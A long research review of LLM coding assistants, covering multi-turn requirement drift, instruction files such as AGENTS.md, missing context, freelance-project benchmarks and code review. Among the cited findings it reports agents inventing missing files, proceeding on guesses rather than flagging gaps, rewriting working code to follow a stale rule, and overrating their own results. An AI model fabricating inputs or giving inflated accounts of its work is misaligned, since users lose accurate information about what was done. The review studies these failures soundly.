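In July 2026, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, ran a related test that included longer jobs. In the version closest to the original, the user left out some details at first and supplied them in two later messages:

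| Task | GPT-5.1, full request | GPT-5.1, in pieces | GPT-5.5, full request | GPT-5.5, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Database queries | 72.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Web research | 49.0% | 45.0% | 65.0% | 46.0% |
| Repairs to real repositories | 72.0% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 80.0% |

The loss almost disappeared in arithmetic but remained large in web research. GPT-5.5's six-point drop on repositories amounts to three of 50 tasks, so it could be chance. There were also fewer pieces than in many of the 2025 conversations, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

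Changing the task partway through did more harm than adding details. In a harder version, the user also corrected earlier statements and switched tasks. GPT-5.5 again solved 80% of the repository tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%. But GPT-5.1 solved none, largely because it used up its allowed tool calls searching the code.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports a smaller average loss of 11.7% when ten models looked up answers in a collection of documents. Repeated attempts at the same question also became less consistent. Looking up answers is quite different from programming, but the problem persisted in tests published as late as September 2026.

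### Continuing, restarting or editing by hand

Continuing to revise a draft makes sense when it is basically right, the next request is specific and someone can check the old features after each round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in FronTalk show that a model can do better when it gets requests in rounds than when it gets them all at once. The evidence for repeating old checks is stronger, because repeating them improved all the models that Ma and colleagues tested and nearly eliminated GPT-4o's forgetting with text requests in FronTalk. For the photo program, the owner could keep a short list of things to try after every revision, such as unticking three photos, opening an empty folder and deleting a locked file.

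Restarting makes more sense when the model has built on a wrong guess, or when each repair causes another fault. The best evidence comes from GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks in the 2025 study:

| How GPT-4o got the information | Score |
|---|---|
| In pieces | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with all earlier ones repeated in every message | 65.3 |
| In pieces, then all repeated in a last message | 76.6 |
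| All pieces in one message in a new conversation | 90.9 |

The last two rows compare a complete request at the end of a muddled conversation with the same information in a fresh one. Scores were more than 14 points lower in the muddled conversation. The difference seems to be smaller with GPT-5.5. After a change of task, it answered 65% of database questions correctly, or 75% if each message restated everything the user currently wanted. It answered 80% correctly when given the request alone in a new conversation.

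Laban and colleagues recommend asking the assistant to collect all the requirements so far and pasting the result into a new conversation. They tested lists they had prepared themselves rather than the assistant's summaries. A summary by the assistant could include one of its wrong guesses, so the user should correct it before pasting it.

A coding agent can start a new conversation and read the existing files, which keeps the working features and drops the muddled discussion. None of these studies measured that option. If the fault is in the basic design, the code may also need replacing. In FronTalk, regenerating the whole site after criticism passed slightly more tests than having GPT-4o revise it (65.3% compared with 63.4%), but these were small websites. Replacing a large program would put far more working code at risk.

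None of the studies tested editing by hand, so the case for it rests on reasoning. To change "Remove" to "Delete" on a button, the user edits one word and knows what has changed. The models in EvoGenUI-Bench had to return the complete source code for every request, however small, so any part of the interface could change. Editing by hand works best when the user can find the right line and knows that nothing else depends on it. If the user doesn't tell a conversational assistant about the edit, its next revision may bring "Remove" back, because its context still contains the old code.

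## What information the user must supply

A model can get many of the facts it needs from the repository and others from its training. The user has to supply the rest, such as why the program exists and who will use it. Tests from 2026 show that adding information often makes no measurable difference, while a wrong instruction can do more harm than a missing one.

### What the code shows and what only people know

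The photo program needs facts of several kinds:

| Source | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The program keeps the oldest copy | The manual names the wrong copy |
| Training | Polish uses *pliki* after 2 and *plików* after 5 | The message is ungrammatical |
| People: purpose | The family wants to free up disk space | "Deleted" photos stay in a folder forever and free no space |
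| People: readers | The main user has never opened a command line | The manual starts with a typed command |
| People: house style | The owner's other programs use *usuń* for "delete" | The button uses *skasuj* |
| People: legal duties | A photo studio has promised clients to keep their originals for two years | The program deletes an original too early |
| People: past decisions | An earlier version matched photos that merely looked alike, and deleted shots taken a second apart | The assistant "improves" the program by bringing this back |

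An assistant has the most trouble guessing the last row, because it can see from the code what the owner chose but not what went wrong before. Readers are also easy to overlook, as the errors in DoGBench showed.

*Reversa* (de Macedo and da Costa, 2026) presents a system whose agents write specifications from old code and label each claim as confirmed, inferred or a gap for a person to fill. In a trial on a COBOL program for a cash machine, it produced 517 claims and recorded 10 gaps. The trial ended before the final comparison between the old program and its replacement, so it doesn't show whether the specifications were good enough.

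In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a fact is in neither the context nor the model's training. They invented four programming libraries and asked models to update code from version 1 to version 2. Each job had 12 requirements. Without the code or the list of changes, the models met no requirements in 154 attempts. With both in the prompt, they met at least nine in 299 of 300 attempts.

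The same researchers then hid individual facts. Each job had eight parts, each of which depended on one value and had four tests. The typical attempt failed eight tests when two values were hidden, 16 when four were hidden, and all 32 when all eight were hidden. A missing fact affected only the work that depended on it. For example, if the owner of the photo program forgets to mention *usuń*, this affects the labels but not the fingerprint function.

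Knowledge from training can also stop working when names change. Working from memory, models that updated code for Pydantic, a popular Python library, usually passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed the library's parts, 66 of 70 attempts passed only 24. An assistant that works well with a public library may therefore do much worse with a company's private one unless it can read that library's code or documentation.

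### How the information reaches the model

The simplest way to supply a fact is to put it in the prompt, but users have to know what is worth including. In *Can Developers Prompt?* (Kruse, Puhlfürß and Maalej, 2024), 20 professionals and 30 students used an LLM to document two Python functions. Some wrote their own prompts and others used a prepared prompt with examples. Those who wrote their own, particularly the students, found the results less readable and less helpful than those who used the prepared prompt did. Some professionals got better documentation just by including the word "Docstring", Python's name for a description inside a function.

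Users can also attach a file, such as a sketch of the window or the studio's contract. This avoids copying errors, but the model must still identify the relevant parts.

An agent can search the repository itself, for example by looking for "delete", reading the matching lines and opening the files that seem relevant. Other systems retrieve similar code automatically and add it to the prompt. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that retrieved examples significantly helped five of seven models when the code's descriptions were incomplete, but none when the descriptions were complete or absent. The examples were probably redundant when the description was complete, and the models may have lacked the guidance to use them without any description.

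Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md save the user from repeating the same facts in every session. Xu and Wu (2026) explain in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that Claude Code and Codex both insert the file as part of a user message, so the model treats its contents as instructions. Code the agent opens later arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank below instructions. This ranking protects them from malicious commands hidden in files and web pages.

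A glossary works in much the same way for translation, and a few rules about number formats in the prompt can also help. Finally, the model can generate questions for the user to answer, which is the only method that doesn't require the user to anticipate what the model will need.

### Instruction files rarely raise success rates

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the 2026 tests, found no significant effect of instruction files on success. It tested Claude Code, Qwen Code, and Codex with two different models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones from 12 less familiar Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files.

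Files generated by the agents lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files raised costs by 20% to 23% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents generally followed the instructions. They used the Python tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Repository overviews didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

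In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found no clear improvement from giving agents an instruction file. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. A possible reason is that some failures don't come from missing project facts. In one attempt that failed only a few tests, the agent had to renew a login before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. A list of project facts wouldn't have prevented that mistake. With only 17 tasks, however, the study could easily have missed a useful gain, since even a 30-point effect would have been statistically significant only 57% of the time.

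Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell by 16.6%. The median total number of tokens barely changed because most were input. The researchers inspected 50 results for obvious failures but didn't measure correctness. Their results may differ from Gloaguen and colleagues' cost findings because the pull requests were limited to 100 changed lines in five files.

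A specific fact can save time. In one of Khatri's repositories, the instruction file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain.

In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) raised coding agents' success rate by improving the guidance through trial and error. A model invented ten small bugs in a repository, tried to fix them and judged its attempts. It then revised the guidance to address the failures, and repeated this process for three to five rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, a small Qwen model solved 25.5% of tasks without guidance, 28.3% with the initial guidance and 33.0% with the revised guidance.

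The revised guidance helped the agent produce a testable change more often, but about 59% of the testable changes were correct with or without it. The researchers limited the context to 16,000 tokens. A stronger model with a larger context may find the right files without the guidance, so this result doesn't conflict with the other results.

Test results are also a poor measure of some benefits of instruction files. Mohammadi and colleagues measured whether agents followed good practices already present in the code, such as storing money as whole cents. A correct written standard raised the share of good choices from 33% to 100%. A project might value this even if the automatic tests pass either way. For the photo program, a useful instruction file would contain the word *usuń* and the reason for exact matching, and could leave out a description of the folders.

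### What projects write down and how often they update it

Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, studied how developers write and maintain these files. Their November study covers 1,000 repositories that had received pull requests from coding agents. Of the more popular half, 66.2% had at least one instruction file, compared with 50.2% of the rest. The researchers found 3,387 files in four formats and sorted their contents into 16 categories. These are some of the results, averaged over the formats:

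| Content | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Rules about what to do or avoid | 81.2% |
| Commands to build, run or install the program | 71.0% |
| Structure of the repository | 70.7% |
| Security and secrets | 29.9% |
| When to update the file or other material | 26.6% |
| Who is responsible for what | 18.8% |

An agent can often work out the build commands and structure. It is much less likely to discover who must approve a change, yet fewer than a fifth of the files include this information.

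Some projects have several instruction files because different agents read different formats. Of the popular repositories with instruction files, 42.2% had more than one format. Of 386 pairs of sections compared on the same topic, 16.1% gave different guidance. In the location-tracking program Dawarich, for example, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md specifies Biome. Not every difference is a mistake, since half of the pairs applied to different parts of a repository.

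The researchers also examined the recorded history of 448 files. The typical file had two edits by one person, and 40.4% had only one edit. A file with one edit may still be correct. The edits mostly added material. For build commands, developers added 959 headings and removed 239. Xu and Wu cite more direct evidence that files become outdated. A check by Treude and Baltes flagged possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories.

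Generating the instruction file automatically doesn't solve the problem. Shanto and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write instruction files using retrieved material, then compared 278 sections with the developers' versions. Only 19.4% fully preserved the developers' meaning, 61.2% partly preserved it, and 19.4% were missing. A current model would probably do better, but it couldn't recover a reason that nobody had written down.

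### Wrong information can be worse than none

Macke and Doyle (2024), in *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, compared the effects of missing and incorrect comments. They gave 164 short Python functions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked the models to write tests for each function. A test passes only if the model correctly predicted what the function does with a given input, so the pass rate is a rough measure of understanding.

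Without comments, 78.5% of GPT-4's tests passed. Adding the correct comments made no significant difference, but adding a comment from a different function lowered the rate to 68.1%. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 44.7% to 22.1%. Removing part of the correct comments had effects too small to support a firm conclusion.

De Macedo and da Costa cite this finding as a reason to label uncertain claims. However, both of Macke and Doyle's models are old, and a comment from an unrelated function is a crude error. The finding also comes from short functions whose code reveals everything they do, so it doesn't show that documentation is useless in a large program. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) reports that models predicted a function's output with 12.8% to 24.5% higher accuracy when its documentation described the code completely and correctly than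 when the documentation came from people or another automatic method.

Tests of newer agents found a similar pattern with outdated rules. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment on good practices, agents chose the better practice 33% of the time when they had no written standard, but never when the standard required the worse one, so deleting that standard would have improved the code.

Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file conflicted with the conventions in the code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of choices. Claude pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. GPT-6 Sol rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed.

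Adding one sentence to the agents' instructions, to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and report each conflict, largely solved this. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests.

The file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, so the sentence could cause trouble where the code is outdated instead. Suppose the owner of the photo program adds a rule that deleted photos must go to a "Removed" folder, but the old code still erases them. An agent that always follows the code might write another function that erases photos. A safer version would apply only to style and have the agent ask about anything that affects the user's files.

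An outdated command usually does less damage than an outdated rule, because the command fails when the agent runs it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three real outdated instructions in 732 runs of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Each instruction appeared in its outdated form, in a corrected form or not at all. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions.

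One instruction gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. They also passed the output through a second command to shorten it, and the system reported the second command's success even though no tests had run. As a result, the first check of the repair tested nothing in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs. The agents usually noticed and recovered, which took Sonnet about two extra tool calls. But none corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same wrong command.

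### Large contexts and buried facts

Context windows can now hold a million tokens, but models don't necessarily use all of that text equally well. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), which Khatri cites, found that models often underused material in the middle of a long prompt.

Mohammadi and colleagues found no such decline in their tests. They moved a needed fact up to 128,000 characters away from where the agent had to use it, and success didn't change. In another test, they stated 16 rules once and then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated tasks. It followed every rule in all seven trials, although the conversation had reached about 140,000 tokens.

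These results are reassuring for ordinary jobs, but 128,000 characters is only about 32,000 tokens, or 3% of GPT-6 Astra's context, and even the longer conversation would fill about 13%. The tests were also easy enough that agents scored at or near the maximum, which could hide a small decline.

Irrelevant text did seem to hurt when agents couldn't avoid it. The researchers added unneeded material to a repository, either in separate documents or inside the files the agent had to edit:

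| Repository | Claude Code succeeded | Codex succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added material | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Extra separate documents | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Extra code in the files to edit | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The samples are too small to show how large the effect is. They suggest that a long manual in its own folder may be harmless, but that thousands of lines of dead code in the photo program's main file could be a problem.

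Reading more didn't make up for missing facts either. On a set of tasks that every configuration completed perfectly, total input ranged from about 294,000 to 3.75 million tokens, mainly because some harnesses took more steps and re-sent the conversation at each one. When the researchers hid half of the required facts from five of the six configurations, all five failed about half of the tests, however much they read.

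### Guessing instead of asking

An agent that lacks a fact can stop and say so, which gives the user a chance to supply it. Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often this happened when they hid all eight values a job required:

| Model and harness | Runs in which the agent said it was blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
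| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 |

In the other runs, the agents continued without the values. Haiku invented the missing files in three of its eight runs. Six to eight runs per model is a small sample, but the gap between Opus and GPT-5 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Haiku also rarely reported being blocked in a separate set of 96 runs, doing so in 13.5% of them.

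A missing value is fairly easy to notice. A vague request, like the one that didn't say whether the oldest copy should have a checkbox, may give no sign that anything is missing. Models also often answer too early when users give a request in pieces. An agent that reliably reports a missing file might still guess in these cases.

An assistant that asked about every detail would be tiresome to use. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) examined rules that users wrote for their agents and found that some users wanted the agent to infer what they meant, especially when little was at stake. The photo program's agent could reasonably choose the picture size itself, but it should ask about the checkbox for the oldest copy.

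*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes an assistant that asks the programmer about design decisions and keeps the answers in an editable record linked to the code. For the photo program, the assistant could record that only exact copies count as matches, because an earlier version lost photos by matching similar ones. A later agent would have this reason as well as the code. The owner would still have to update the record after changing their mind, or it could mislead agents as an outdated instruction file could.

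## Whole projects, from request to delivered software

An assistant can build a good window, write a clear manual and translate both into correct Polish, and the product can still be unusable if these parts are inconsistent with one another. Agents can now finish some software tasks that would take a person about a week. But in tests on paid freelance projects of many kinds, the best agent tested by July 2026 produced work a client would accept for fewer than one in six projects.

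### One renamed button

Suppose the photo program no longer erases anything. It moves photos to its "Removed" folder and keeps them there for 30 days, but the button still reads "Delete", and the owner's family is afraid to press it. The owner tells a coding agent to rename the button "Move to trash". The agent changes one entry in the English catalog, and the new label appears on the screen. All of this is now out of date:

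| Place | What is still there | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| English messages | "Delete {count} files?" and "{count} photos deleted" | The new wording, singular and plural |
| Hidden name for screen readers, if the code sets one | "Delete" | "Move to trash" |
| Interface tests | A script that looks for a button reading "Delete" | The new label |
| Polish button | *Usuń* | *Przenieś do kosza*, with 17 characters instead of 4 |
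| Polish messages | *Usunąć 5 plików?* and the other number forms | *Przenieść 5 plików do kosza?* and the other forms |
| English manual | "Press Delete", and a question about "deleted" photos | The new label and matching explanations |
| Polish manual | The old Polish label | The new one, copied exactly |
| Screenshots in both manuals | Pictures of the old button | New pictures |
| Glossary | *usuń* for "delete" | An entry for "move to trash" |

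Several ordinary checks would find nothing wrong. The two catalogs still have the same entries and placeholders, and the Polish manual still matches the English one because both have the old label. A search for "Delete" would find the steps in the manual but miss the pictures and any heading such as "Getting rid of duplicates".

The new label is also slightly false. On most computers, "trash" means the system's own folder for deleted files, so someone who wants a photo back will look there and won't find it. The programmer could make the program use the system's trash, but then the 30-day rule might no longer apply and the page on recovering photos would need rewriting. The owner could also choose a different label. The agent can point out the problem, but the owner has to decide how to fix it.

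Scripts can avoid some of the copying. The manual's source can contain the catalog entry's name instead of the label, and a script can fill in the current English or Polish label each time it builds the manual. Another script can open the program in both languages and retake the screenshots. Neither script would correct a sentence that wrongly says deletion is permanent, but a coding agent can look for such sentences if the manuals are in the repository.

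### Four steps at 90%

Treat the rename as four steps: the code, the English manual, the Polish text and the screenshots. If each succeeds 90% of the time, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all four succeed is:

`0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656`

That is about 66%, so roughly one rename in three leaves something wrong. For the whole job to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed 97.4% of the time.

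Real failures are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands where the photos go may get the code, the manual and the translation all wrong. The whole job would succeed 90% of the time if all the failures happened in the same attempts, and 60% of the time if no two happened in the same attempt.

Checking each step before starting the next helps a great deal. Suppose a check finds a share *c* of the failures and the agent then gets one more try, which also succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that a step ends up right is `0.9 + 0.1 × c × 0.9`:

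| Failures the check finds | One step right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Half | 94.5% | 79.7% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 89.3% |
| All | 99.0% | 96.1% |

The timing of checks also matters. With a single perfect check at the end, and one complete redo if it finds an error, the job succeeds 88% of the time and takes 5.4 steps of work on average. Perfect checks between steps raise the success rate to 96% and reduce the average work to 4.4 steps, because errors are caught before later steps build on them. For example, a mistake in the manual is caught before the manual is translated.

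These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that a check never rejects good work and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A check also has to use evidence that wasn't used in the step being checked, so the Polish manual has to be checked against the running program, not the English manual.

### Three developers and one forum

In *NoCodeGPT*, Monteiro, Castelo Branco and colleagues (2023) had three developers rebuild a small question-and-answer forum using only code from ChatGPT, at a time when people copied code out of a chat window. The forum needed six functions: registering, logging in, and creating and deleting questions and answers. It had a front end (the pages in the browser) and a back end (the server and database).

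| Experience | Prompts | Prompts to fix bugs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years, and had written the original forum | 65 | 28 | Finished |
| Master's student with two years of experience | 53 | 24 | Finished |
| Fourth-year student with no professional experience | 46 | 24 | Completed none of the six functions |

The novice got pages for registering and logging in, but the pages couldn't connect to the code on the server. A necessary file was missing, and ChatGPT didn't supply it even when asked. ChatGPT correctly traced the fault to the connection between the pages and the server code, but kept proposing earlier versions that had already failed. The novice gave up after 18 attempts, having also struggled to put the code in the right folders and been unable to return to the last version that worked.

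The master's student had trouble with the same connection at first and needed 17 more prompts to get the login working. For the remaining functions, the student built each page with made-up data and tested it before asking ChatGPT to join the code from both halves. Because the student had already tested each page, a fault that appeared after joining was probably in the connection.

The novice and the master's student wrote the same number of bug-fixing prompts, so persistence doesn't explain the different results. The researchers concluded it was unrealistic to expect non-developers to build a working web application this way. Three people are too few to show how much skill matters, and the most experienced one had already built the same forum by hand.

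### A health project in five days

In *Leveraging Generative AI Tools to Support the Development of Digital Solutions*, Rodriguez, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to recreate a text-messaging system they had already built to encourage people in a diabetes prevention program. They started with behavioral theory and sample messages, then moved on to requirements, design and code. ChatGPT played a researcher, an architect and a developer in turn, each starting from the previous role's output. Experts approved the results of each phase before the next began.

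The team reported that ChatGPT produced in five days what had originally taken more than 200 hours of expert work. That output was far less than a finished product and included code for only one function, which was supposed to calculate how a patient's engagement changed over three weeks. The first version calculated a weekly score instead. Later versions did what the team wanted, but the researchers concluded that an experienced developer would have written the function faster.

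Checking between phases probably kept errors from spreading, but the team had also built the original, so they could tell when ChatGPT's output departed from it and correct it. A team with a new idea couldn't do that. Eleven evaluators gave mostly positive ratings, but they knew which output was ChatGPT's, and only two had a background in computer science. The case is better evidence that ChatGPT speeds up writing planning documents than that it speeds up building software.

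### Builders who can't program

After the forum experiment, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that removed some of the novice's difficulties. It saved each file in the right folder, added the relevant code to every prompt and let users return to an earlier version. Nine of 14 students with limited web development experience finished a small task manager or forum without writing code. The study had no comparison group using plain ChatGPT, and the new forum had five required functions instead of six, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. The students also knew more about computers than the photo program's typical user would.

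Coding agents now do most of what that tool did. The best models of November 2026 pass more than 90% of the tests in Vibe Code Bench, whose requests use nontechnical language. This result is encouraging for people who can't program, but it is only indirect evidence, because the benchmark's designers had already decided exactly what each application should do. Someone building their own program has to make those decisions and recognize when the result is wrong.

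### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a benchmark of real freelance work in which an agent gets the client's description and files and has to deliver the finished product. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about $580 per project. The projects include web applications, but also architecture, animation, audio and jewelry design.

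Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's version and decide whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports these results for newer models:

| Model | Automation rate |
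|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's earlier score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

Some of the improvement comes from how the models were run. For the last three, the researchers used Claude Code or Codex, gave the agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and allowed up to 24 hours per project. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. The researchers also added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files, took screenshots and compared the result with the client's request. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center says this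 improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work, but doesn't report by how much.

One failure closely resembles the stale screenshots in the photo manual. A client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model with no surface textures and used an image generator to make a good-looking picture. Each file opened correctly, but the picture didn't show the bathroom in the model.

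An LLM judge would have missed many such problems. The Center adjusted one until its average matched human verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help compare two agents, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular project is ready for a client.

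### Software tasks by length

METR measures how long a software task an agent can complete, counting the time a skilled person would need instead of the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, professionals do the work under timed conditions. An agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. One way to write that curve is:

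`chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)`

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With an invented *b* of 1 and a horizon of 40 hours, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on a 10-hour task and a 20% chance on a 160-hour one.

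GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have risen quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

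On November 20, METR published new results with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

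The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

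Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How a week of work and 15.8% can both be right

A model that completes week-long software tasks won't necessarily complete most freelance projects, even though their median human time was 11.5 hours, as 新智元 reports. METR's tasks are mainly programming, machine learning and computer security, while many of the freelance projects require agents to operate design or video software, which they still do badly. In the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as the human time rose. A skilled person may quickly transcribe a piece of music that an agent can't, even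 if the agent can write hours' worth of code in minutes. The two results also come from different models, Fable 5 and the newer GPT-6 Astra.

The standards also differ. METR's main tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that software can check. Its update also included more open-ended work, such as designing new tests for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 came much closer than those of a year earlier. The article also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones.

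Naam (2026) tries to measure that gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimated time horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because Naam estimated the horizons from a general index of model ability, not from METR's own tests of those models, and because some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The gap is probably real even if its size is wrong, since its direction agrees with what OpenAI reported.

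Context accounts for some of it. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. In ordinary work, much of what a developer needs to know is in old conversations and colleagues' memories. Even the freelance projects leave out much of this context, and each ends with one delivery to the client, with no later requests for changes. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that these projects are so self-contained that a high score wouldn't mean agents could do a whole job.

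Partial credit also makes results look better than an accept-or-reject decision does. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on a rubric for real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and research planning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

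A model can pass most individual tests and still produce few applications that pass all of them. Claude Fable 5.2 has a 93.8% pass rate in Vibe Code Bench. If failures were independent, an application with 40 tests would pass all of them only about 8% of the time at that rate (0.938^40). Failures probably cluster in the harder applications, so the real share of applications that pass every test should be higher.

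## What experts still correct, and what checking costs

Tests can show that a change works, but someone still has to decide whether it belongs in the program. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that METR showed them. Companies that adopt coding agents write much more code but wait longer for approval. An assistant therefore saves time only if checking and repairing its work is faster than doing the job by hand.

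### What tests leave to the reviewer

Suppose an agent adds a button to the photo program that restores photos from the "Removed" folder. The tests remove ten photos, restore them and find all ten back in place. A reviewer who knows the program could still object:

| What the reviewer judges | What is wrong with the new button |
|---|---|
| Fit with the rest of the program | The program already had a function for moving files, and the agent wrote another, so a later repair to one won't reach the other |
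| Security | The button reads each photo's old location from a file that other programs can edit, so a tampered entry could make it write anywhere on the disk |
| Maintainability | The 30-day limit appears as a number in four places, and anyone who changes it has to find them all |
| Purpose | The button leaves a copy in "Removed", although the owner wants to free disk space |

A test could catch some of these faults, but only if someone had thought of them beforehand.

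Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and collected 2,590 survey responses. One developer described an AI tool's change that fixed a problem in a mail program but damaged the view people use almost all the time, which the team noticed only after merging it. Another works in a repository with more than 22,000 projects, where an agent may not discover that a different project has already settled how to do something. A reviewer may also know which of two styles the team is abandoning, while the agent finds plenty of examples of both in old code.

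### Working changes that maintainers reject

In METR's study of 296 changes, agents scored about 24 percentage points higher on automatic tests than in maintainers' reviews, even after correction for disagreement among maintainers. Fussy reviewers could produce such a gap by rejecting nearly finished work, so METR also asked how close each change was to being mergeable and counted anything above 80% as a pass. About 85% of the human changes met this easier standard, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

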